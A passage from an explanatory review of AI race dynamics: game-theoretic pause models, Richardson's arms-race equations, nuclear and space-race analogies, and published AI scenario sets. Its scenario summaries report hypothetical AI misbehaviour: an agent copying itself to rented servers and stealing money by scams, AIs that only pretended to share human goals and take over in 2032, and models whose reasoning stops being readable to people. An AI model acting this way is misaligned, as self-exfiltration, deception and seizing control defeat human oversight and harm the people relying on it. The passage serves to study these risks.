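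A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* if control is lost. In the 2013 race model, a disaster was worth 0, but here *C* can be several times larger than the prize.

Roussel and colleagues draw maps of the results, and their formulas give exact thresholds. For two equally capable states:

| Conditions | Cost *C* above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost *C* above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
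|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads nearly decisive | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about who will win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, small leads nearly decisive | 0.8 | 5.9 |

On the first row, both states race if they think a loss of control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If the states think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in the world of Trust, a stag hunt in which each state pauses if it expects the other to. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

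A mutual pause is harder to reach if one state is ahead. Under the conditions of the first row, if the leader has an advantage of 0.2 (racing is worth 0.15 on the same scale), the laggard pauses only when *C* is above about 3.6. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state that is behind needs more persuading to pause. Subversion is still safer than a race, with a chance of disaster under 6 percent instead of 15 percent, because the pausing leader wins more often than not.

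The thresholds depend heavily on the 15 percent risk assigned to racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If that risk were 5 percent, the 1.6 in the table would become 2.9. They also treat each state as a single rational actor, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An American president faces an election every four years, and a party that wants to keep power may put winning the next vote ahead of the country's interests over decades.

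Since leaders act on the cost they perceive, Roussel and colleagues look for signs that concern is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that governments then founded. This is weak evidence about *C*, because signing a declaration or opening an institute required little of a government and obliged no one to train models more slowly. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the work by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the conditions for a moratorium hold now is "a separate question".

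### Which game are the superpowers playing?

Katzke and Futerman derive the stag hunt from the assumptions behind racing. A state has reason to race for superintelligence only if it believes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally on that prospect. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply that a race would probably end in war between great powers, loss of control, or the erosion of liberal democracy. Cooperation would then serve each state's interest, provided that states can check on one another. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few ties to the wider economy, conditions under which verification has worked in the past. That expectation may be wrong, because today's frontier companies sell their models to the public, and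 a project that grew out of one of them would share its data centres and staff with an ordinary business.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain more of their reasoning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They start with payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept, then revise them three times. They use the payoff numbers only to rank outcomes.

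| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Models that predict restraint assign a lower value to a mutual race because it raises several risks, such as misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving technical alignment would remove only some of these. The models also assign a lower value to racing alone because the winner may not gain control over anyone. A lead of several AI generations might bring dominance where a lead of one would not, and a state that falls behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

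Only the last revision produces a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant after the third row. But a state with those payoffs still loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival, and it avoids the worst outcome if the rival races, so racing remains the better choice unless the rival is certain to hold back. In the fourth row, holding back is better if the probability that the rival holds back is above one third. The increase from 3 to 5 represents the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, and an advocate of racing doubts that those benefits are available. Katzke and Futerman do not need to add them, because in their account the risk of losing control already makes racing against a restrained rival worth less than mutual restraint.

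Babic and Wong (2026) also see a stag hunt, but for a different reason. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, published in *Fortune*, they argue that a race needs a prize only one side can enjoy, whereas any number of people can use the same AI model. The reward for cooperating, in their account, is the commercial gains from AI and the avoidance of mutual mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. This describes trade in models and chips well, but it doesn't answer those who fear domination, since two rivals cannot both hold military supremacy. The game is also defined by how governments rank the outcomes, and whether people can share a good doesn't settle that ranking.

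Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three risks for a country that starts a race. It may lose, it may provoke a war, or humanity may lose control of the technology. They are cautious about predicting war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. War would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly, or if a race worsened the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But the disbelief that makes a preventive war less likely also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control, which keeps *C* low in Roussel and colleagues' terms.

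Rendall and colleagues also point to a form of cooperation that doesn't require anyone to slow down. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would correspond to a higher *g*.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, and that China is still in the contest. He feared that an authoritarian state with such an advantage could make its rule permanent. An international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" to him, in a line that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. If the rival will race anyway and a defeat can never be reversed, a country that holds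 back alone gets the outcome ranked last in every row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table.

A permanent advantage also weakens the mechanism that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back because a firm that cheats would then face a race. Rivals can't punish the cheat this way if it has already gained a decisive strategic advantage by the time they notice. The model doesn't include this possibility. A lead raises the leader's profits and reduces the follower's, but the follower stays in business.

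Aschenbrenner accounted for the danger of losing control. He wanted the United States to build "a healthy lead" and "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment at the critical moment. The lead would also let Washington oversee an international safety regime. The 2013 race model supports part of this plan, since a wider gap makes the leader safer. Some in Washington were receptive to the argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 report.

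Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator to power at home. Their own doubts that either country would start a preventive war weaken the first objection, and the one about Washington's priorities could lapse with a change of government. A more basic problem with the plan is that a sprint widens the lead only if the rival cannot match it. If China sped up in response, the United States might have no more time for alignment than before, while both countries' systems advanced faster.

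Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that will race no matter what. They call that case unrealistic because a rival's choice depends partly on the state's own. Aschenbrenner treats it as very close to the actual situation.

### The beliefs that decide the answer

Fear of losing control can make up for a lack of trust. In Roussel and colleagues' model, take two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and the conditions of the first row of their table. The payoffs then give the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which a state does better to pause itself:

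| How bad a loss of control is, compared with the value of a safe win (*C*) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8.9 | almost none |

Two governments could therefore agree that the rival has a 50 percent chance of pausing and still choose differently, because one sets *C* at 2 and the other at 5. Evidence that makes the danger more vivid favors restraint, as does evidence that the rival is trustworthy.

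How bad defeat would be matters at least as much. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing safely is never worth less than 0, but someone who fears permanent totalitarian rule would put it far below that. If the formula is extended to cover this case, no degree of danger makes a mutual pause stable between equal states once a safe defeat is about 39 percent as bad as a loss of control. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone may well put defeat below that threshold, while someone who expects a costly but survivable accident may put it above. This is another form of the enmity in the 2013 model, and much of the dispute between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about how bad defeat would be.

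The fear of losing control and the fear of defeat may also rise together. A government that comes to believe an AI could overpower its makers will probably also believe that it could overpower their enemies. Alarm about superintelligence can therefore strengthen both the wish to stop and the wish to win, and it favours restraint only if the fear of losing control grows faster.

Another disagreement concerns safety research. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Advocates of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report their view, think that progress on alignment depends on having powerful models to study and to use as researchers. If so, slowing capabilities slows safety too, and the threshold might never catch up with a firm that paused above it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if the race goes twice as fast, researchers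 have half as long to use each generation of models before the next arrives, so less safety work gets done at every level of capability. They add that some of the necessary work, such as passing laws and negotiating with rivals, does not speed up as models improve.

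## How well does the Cold War arms race fit AI?

Race models reduce AI competition to a trade-off between speed and precaution. Politicians and journalists, like many researchers, more often compare it with the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The value of those lessons depends on how much the two contests have in common, starting with whether AI competition is an arms race.

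### What counts as an arms race

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads them to compete in building up their military strength. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace set a stricter test, under which two countries of roughly equal strength are in an arms race if their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time and they are responding to each other rather than to pressures at home. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 25 percent.

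Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepted that the United States and China are arguably comparable rivals, but he found military spending on AI far too small. One estimate put AI research at $5 billion of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent, so doubling it in a year would have raised the whole budget by only that much. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the budget.

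Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, far above Wallace's 10 percent. This spending meets Wallace's standard for speed but fails the other two parts of his test, because it comes from companies, mostly in the hope of profit.

### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the standard mathematical description of an arms race:

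dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are two countries' stocks of arms, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which those stocks grow. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The fatigue terms, *a* and *b*, measure how much the cost of a country's own weapons slows its arming. The grievance terms, *g* and *h*, lead a country to arm even against a rival that has no weapons.

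Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, which happens at x = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*), with a matching formula for y. This balance is stable only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs fear. Suppose both countries start with no arms, *a* = *b* = 0.2, and *g* = *h* = 1. The two runs below differ only in how strongly the countries react to each other.

| Years | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.1 | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.3 |
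|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In the first run, each country's arms grow by 1 − 0.1x a year, where x is its current level of arms, so growth slows and stops at 10. In the second, they grow by 1 + 0.1x a year, so every addition speeds up the next one, and arms eventually double about every seven years.

Even contented countries can end up in the second pattern. If *g* and *h* are −1, so that each country would disarm if left alone, and *k* and *l* are still 0.3, the two countries' arms balance at 10 each, but the balance is unstable. Both countries disarm completely if they start at 9 each, and arm without limit if they start at 11 each. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's conclusion that much of what people blame as aggressive intent "is really only defensiveness".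 His model is an early mathematical form of the security dilemma.

The evidence for the equations is thin. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million, almost exactly in line with the total, as the unstable case predicts. But he had only four data points, and Smith notes that military industries growing for domestic reasons would produce the same curve. Later studies found few stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan were a promising case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

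Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) instead lets countries choose how much to build and whether to attack. In one outcome, two equal states stop arming once neither would gain enough from a short sprint to make it worthwhile. If a few months of rapid AI progress could bring a decisive strategic advantage, there might be no such stopping point. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to the reactions in Richardson's equations. Once the lag is long enough, a steady balance can turn into repeating cycles of build-up, fatigue and renewed fear. Governments that learn of a rival's AI model only when it is released react with such a lag.

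### What happened in the nuclear race

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Belfield and Ruhl recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans did not know this. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the head of an Allied intelligence mission concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. According to the *Rotblat Account*, he left before Christmas 1944, once that reason was gone. Most of his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945.

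The project had acquired other purposes by then, above all the war with Japan, so it did not continue purely out of habit. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start in 1942, given what they knew. They argue that better intelligence would have delayed nuclear weapons, partly because the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets.

The United States made a similar mistake in peacetime when it built up its missiles in the late 1950s to close the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Army and Navy doubted the gap, but they had little influence on policy. In 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, and the government kept that figure secret for years. The rush to build missiles hastened the current situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

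Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, writes that officials and scientists expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest. It came almost four years sooner. American intelligence had earlier overrated the German programme, which hardly existed.

The United States made the first attempt at control in 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body ownership of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

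Later agreements depended on verification, so negotiators limited what they could check. The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side, because each could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. It put no limit on warheads, which could not be counted that way, and the competition moved there as both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further. It eliminated a whole class of weapons, and inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of one missile factory in each country.

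### Six features compared

**Who builds it.** Governments ordered and owned nuclear weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes AI companies as driven by profit, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see a closer resemblance, because large corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. The ambition may be comparable, but corporations can raise money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop these projects simply by cancelling their budgets.

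**Civilian use.** Civilian use makes AI less like a weapon, but in Richardson's equations it also makes a race to build AI harder to stop. Warheads earn nothing, which is why Richardson's fatigue term is positive. Frontier AI has paying customers, so building more of it is less of a burden. In the stable run above, fatigue was 0.2 and fear was 0.1. If commercial income cut fatigue to 0.05, the countries would arm without limit even if fear stayed at 0.1.

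Richardson's arms race model implicitly assumes that each addition to a country's arsenal brings it no more benefit than the last. Smith cites an argument that the model breaks down when returns increase, because the leader pulls further ahead and its rivals look for other kinds of weapon. AI that speeds up AI research would have increasing returns, so an AI race could be shorter than the Cold War and end less evenly, unless rivals can copy the leader.

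**Copying and theft.** Soviet spies took designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A trained AI model is a file that a thief with enough chips can run. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even wartime levels of secrecy would leave rivals close behind, giving the leader little time for safety work at the end. Several proposals in her review therefore treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, the physical input that a government can track and withhold.

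Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that progress in AI is fairly easy to fake, so a country might exhaust itself imitating a capability nobody has. Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile launchers, since inspectors can find them and count their chips. But a limit on chips would probably have the same weakness as the SALT limit on launchers, because developers could still compete by training better models on the same number of chips.

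**Danger to the builder.** Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they have no aims of their own. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as a risk without precedent in earlier arms races, and Katja Grace objected to the arms race analogy on similar grounds in TIME in 2023. Mateusz quotes a description of the contest for superintelligence as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. In Richardson's equations, a country's own weapons cost it money but never threaten it. If leaders believed in the danger, it would act like extra fatigue, whereas profit reduces fatigue. Raising fatigue from 0.2 to 0.35 in the runaway case makes the two countries' arms level off at 20 each.

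Arms races also have no finish line, as Smith notes, but many people who speak of an AI race treat superintelligence as the finish line.

### The space race as an alternative

The main alternative analogy is the race to the Moon, which avoids the objection that AI is not a weapon. The two governments tried to outdo each other in public. One study in Hatz's review stresses prestige as a motive and suggests that it may also motivate the United States and China today. Companies behave somewhat similarly when they announce a new model with a list of record test scores.

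Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* accepts that the rhetoric about AI resembles that of the space race, but rejects most other parallels. Putting a satellite into orbit or a person on the Moon was an event everyone could recognise, while AI improves continuously and researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence. Space technology mainly changed telecommunications and aerospace, whereas people expect AI to affect every sector. The first country to reach the Moon kept that distinction, but a lead in AI may last only until the next release.

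Scott also recalls that the space race led to the Outer Space Treaty, which the two powers signed in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, while they were still competing. The treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but did not limit the race to the Moon. Like the exchange of testers between Alder and Birch, it is an example of cooperation without a slowdown. It is less useful as a precedent for safety, because a failed rocket on either side would not have endangered the whole world.

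### The critics and the defenders

Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes her and develops the point by comparing AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

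Roff's description fits most of what AI does now. But Hatz finds that scholars who refuse to call AI competition as a whole an arms race still accept that it could include one over military uses. The comparison with electricity is also limited by how fast AI might advance. Scharre's own figures show Europe's share of world manufacturing rising from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, which gave other countries decades to see what was happening. Rivals would not have decades if superintelligence arrived as quickly as its advocates expect.

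Another objection to Scharre's spending test is that a company can train a model for business customers and later license it to an army, so the cost of training never appears in a defence budget. Scharre still considers the competition dangerous. He fears that armies will hand decisions to machines to keep pace with each other, and that they will field systems before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that crashed in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect that caused the crash. Its manager blamed a funding deadline, so the pressure came from the budget process rather than from a foreign rival.

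In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl compared warnings of an "AI gap" with China to the missile gap. They wrote that the warnings ignored the dominance of the United States and its allies in chips, influential research and talent. More than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there after graduating. But the early Soviet bomb illustrates the opposite risk, that a government that discounts every warning will eventually miss a real one. Their evidence is also four years old, and Scott, writing later, notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have kept innovating despite American restrictions on chips. These objections don't undermine Belfield and Ruhl's advice, which is to improve intelligence rather than become complacent.

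Recent defenders of the nuclear comparison mostly concede that the technologies differ. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it supplies terms for strategic problems, shows which policies will not carry over, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, as the Baruch Plan does for international control of AI. This is a good defence of using the analogy in research but a weaker one of using it in political speech, where speakers usually leave out the differences. The American commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", for example, borrowed the policy without the caution about where the analogy fails.

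Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a stronger claim, that AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because each can be used for great good and great harm. They propose a version of nuclear deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The comparison captures the scale of the possible harm but fits the tools of control less well, because nuclear inspectors look for rare materials with few civilian uses, while the most capable AI runs on the same kind of chips as ordinary commercial services.

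*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives practical reasons for keeping to the nuclear model: the risks are comparable in scale, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. It acknowledges that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties would also offer lessons, but says that covering several frameworks would be too much for one short argument. Familiarity makes an analogy persuasive without making it accurate, but the paper is about military AI, where the nuclear analogy fits best.

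Rendall and colleagues worry that a state losing ground in an AI race might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system during the Cold War. Mateusz considers a race in which neither side gains a decisive advantage. AI progress might stall, or the two sides might drift into showdown diplomacy and proxy wars, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In the second case, the Cold War analogy would describe what happens when an attempt to win outright fails.

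### AI competition since 2023

Since 2023, AI has most resembled the nuclear arms race in how American leaders talk and justify policy. The government published a plan called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, said that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The missile gap led to the same choice to build first and assess the danger later. The claim that China is racing may also be premature. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

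American restrictions on chip exports, which began in 2022, also follow nuclear practice by withholding a critical input. Richardson's model suggests that cutting off exports leads a rival to arm faster. He later redefined each country's arms as its defence spending minus its exports to the other side, because he saw trade as a form of cooperation. On that definition, a country that cuts off exports becomes more threatening even if its defence spending does not rise.

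The Cold War analogy has been a poor guide to who would build AI and who would ask to slow down. Companies have supplied most of the money and built the leading models, while AI has remained a tiny part of the American defence budget. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies publicly called for pacing AI development. Missile manufacturers had little reason to ask for this, because their missiles were not at risk of escaping their control. The closest nuclear precedent is the physicists who pressed for international control while the bomb was still secret. The government they worked for could ignore them, whereas company heads can slow their own laboratories, though they would lose customers to competitors that did not slow down.

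## How do published scenario sets use race and cooperation?

Research institutes and governments have published sets of four or more AI scenarios, and several divide them by something other than rivalry. Using the Cold War as the model for AI gives two futures, an arms race and an arms treaty. How a set is divided matters because it can only include the combinations that its divisions allow.

### Restraint without agreement

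The set closest to the two-way split comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that if companies build superintelligence soon, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out. Their four scenarios describe how governments might respond.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them for a moratorium that could last decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and hopes to use it to control AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" resembles the world of 2025, where companies race one another and governments mostly leave them alone. In "Threat of Sabotage", the United States and China threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous projects, and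 development stays slow because both believe the threats. This is close to the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. One is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
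| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, not measurements, and they openly favour the halt. The table still shows two things about Threat of Sabotage that a single label would hide. It is a slowdown without an agreement, which they describe as a halt through threats "rather than cooperation". They also rate the danger of losing control as lower than in a race, but the danger of war as equal to that in the National Project.

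The two race scenarios also differ in their risk of misuse. Misuse is rated high only in Light-Touch, where Barnett and Scher expect companies to release very capable models openly. The National Project is the more deliberate race, but its misuse rating is low because one government keeps the models to itself. A race can therefore either concentrate or spread control of dangerous models, which affects how many people can get hold of them.

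Threat of Sabotage requires projects to be secure enough that terrorists cannot steal the models, but open enough that a rival government can watch and disrupt them. The rival must also be able to act before anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett and Scher think these conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they doubt the conditions will last. Keeping each side's projects visible might take so much coordination that the standoff would come to resemble the Off Switch.

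Barnett and Scher's cooperative scenario also has two separable parts, an off switch and a halt. Countries could build the switch and leave it unused, which would be cooperation without a slowdown. They want governments to have the option to halt ready because they see too little political will to do so now. They list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, since it provides time without settling how development should resume.

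### What the agreement would contain

In November 2025 the same team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and be monitored, and smaller runs would need no permission.

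This limit is far below the amount of computation used to train current models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. The Centre for Future Generations uses an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 3, which is 460 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and because each year better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same number of operations. Because of these improvements in algorithms, the treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check for it through interviews and whistleblowers. To enforce the limit on training, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them.

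Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. In the most cooperative scenario in the MIRI set, the coalition would therefore use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on countries that refuse to join, and would sabotage their projects if necessary.

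They concede that the plan has several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the system needed to carry out the plan could open some paths to authoritarian rule. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist.

### Speed and concentration

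In *Advanced AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios on a chart whose axes are the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. They describe the positions as approximate. Race and cooperation appear as two of the scenarios, "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy", rather than as axes. The other three are "The Plateau", "Big AI" and "Take-off". Each scenario has two endings, so the set contains ten futures.

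The set is built from separate questions about American–Chinese rivalry and a binding international limit, so a scenario can include both or neither. The team tested pairs and triplets of answers for plausibility instead of judging every complete combination.

The Centre for Future Generations excluded every future in which the two governments race but AI cannot speed up AI research at least threefold. The team reasoned that governments would probably not treat weaker AI as a national security priority. The missile gap is a reason to doubt this, because the United States built up its missile forces in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. The set leaves out a similar mistake, in which states race for an AI advantage that never arrives.

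The team also revised its initial assumption that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After feedback, it accepted that rival states might instead settle into a long, hostile balance, so it added a second ending for the arms race.

Cooperation does not mean slow progress here either. The team projected the same initial growth in the size of the largest training run, 3.25-fold a year, for the Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios. Growth then drops sharply in Diplomacy after an AI accident, and it also drops in one ending of the Arms Race because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips.

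### Same beginning, different endings

The paired endings show what Özcan and colleagues think decides the outcome once the world has started to race or cooperate. In Arms Race, the United States brings its three leading AI companies into a secret government project, and China merges its companies' efforts and steals American models. In July 2028, China proposes a pause on military AI, but the United States refuses because it cannot verify one.

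The endings "Hot War" and "Multipolar World" follow the same AI race and differ in how China acts against Taiwan. In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on the island, and largely automated command systems on both sides retaliate within seconds. In "Multipolar World", China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action. The United States then agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same, and outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories. The two countries reach this agreement out of fear of war, much as in Threat of Sabotage.

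Diplomacy begins with an AI agent called Nova copying itself to rented servers and stealing about $140,000 through scams. Governments then pool money for safety research, and later the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, although each country keeps developing them in private. This agreement leads to two endings, which differ mainly in whether alignment research succeeds. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect deception inside a model, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty. In "Unstable Pause", new models stop reasoning in language that people can read, and the ban on releases keeps outside safety researchers away from the models they need to study. In 2031 both governments start limited pilots that each side's generals treat as a sprint.

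Take-off is a race from the start. Governments back their leading companies, and developers postpone safety work that might delay them by six months. In "Loss of Control", most advanced AIs have only been pretending to share human goals, and in 2032 they take over. In "The Cognitive Revolution", the AIs act broadly for human welfare, and the world becomes healthier and richer, though people have largely stopped governing themselves.

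The scenarios Plateau and Big AI fit neither the race nor the cooperation label. In Plateau, AI progress stalls for lack of good data, and talk of an arms race fades although the trade war between the United States and China goes on. One ending is mild. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from an openly released model and use it for mass cyberattacks. In Big AI, three American companies hold about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to restrict their use of data, they jointly threaten to withdraw and the EU backs down, so cooperation between rivals leaves the public worse off.

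### Who gains power, and who has access

Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote eight geopolitical scenarios for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The RAND newsletter that announced them, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), presents AGI as a possible cause of change in the world order. The three examples that Geopolitic.ro (2025) reprints vary in how centralised development is and which countries it strengthens.

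In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens American rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors are developing AGI until a large-scale malfunction leads the world to halt their work. Sorting these scenarios into race or cooperation would group the first two as races, though their outcomes for the United States are nearly opposite. It would class the third as cooperation and omit the accident that caused the halt.

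The British government's first set shows how much can depend on access. Officials wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts, and published it in 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) have five scores each, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Three of them matter here:

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
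| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 |

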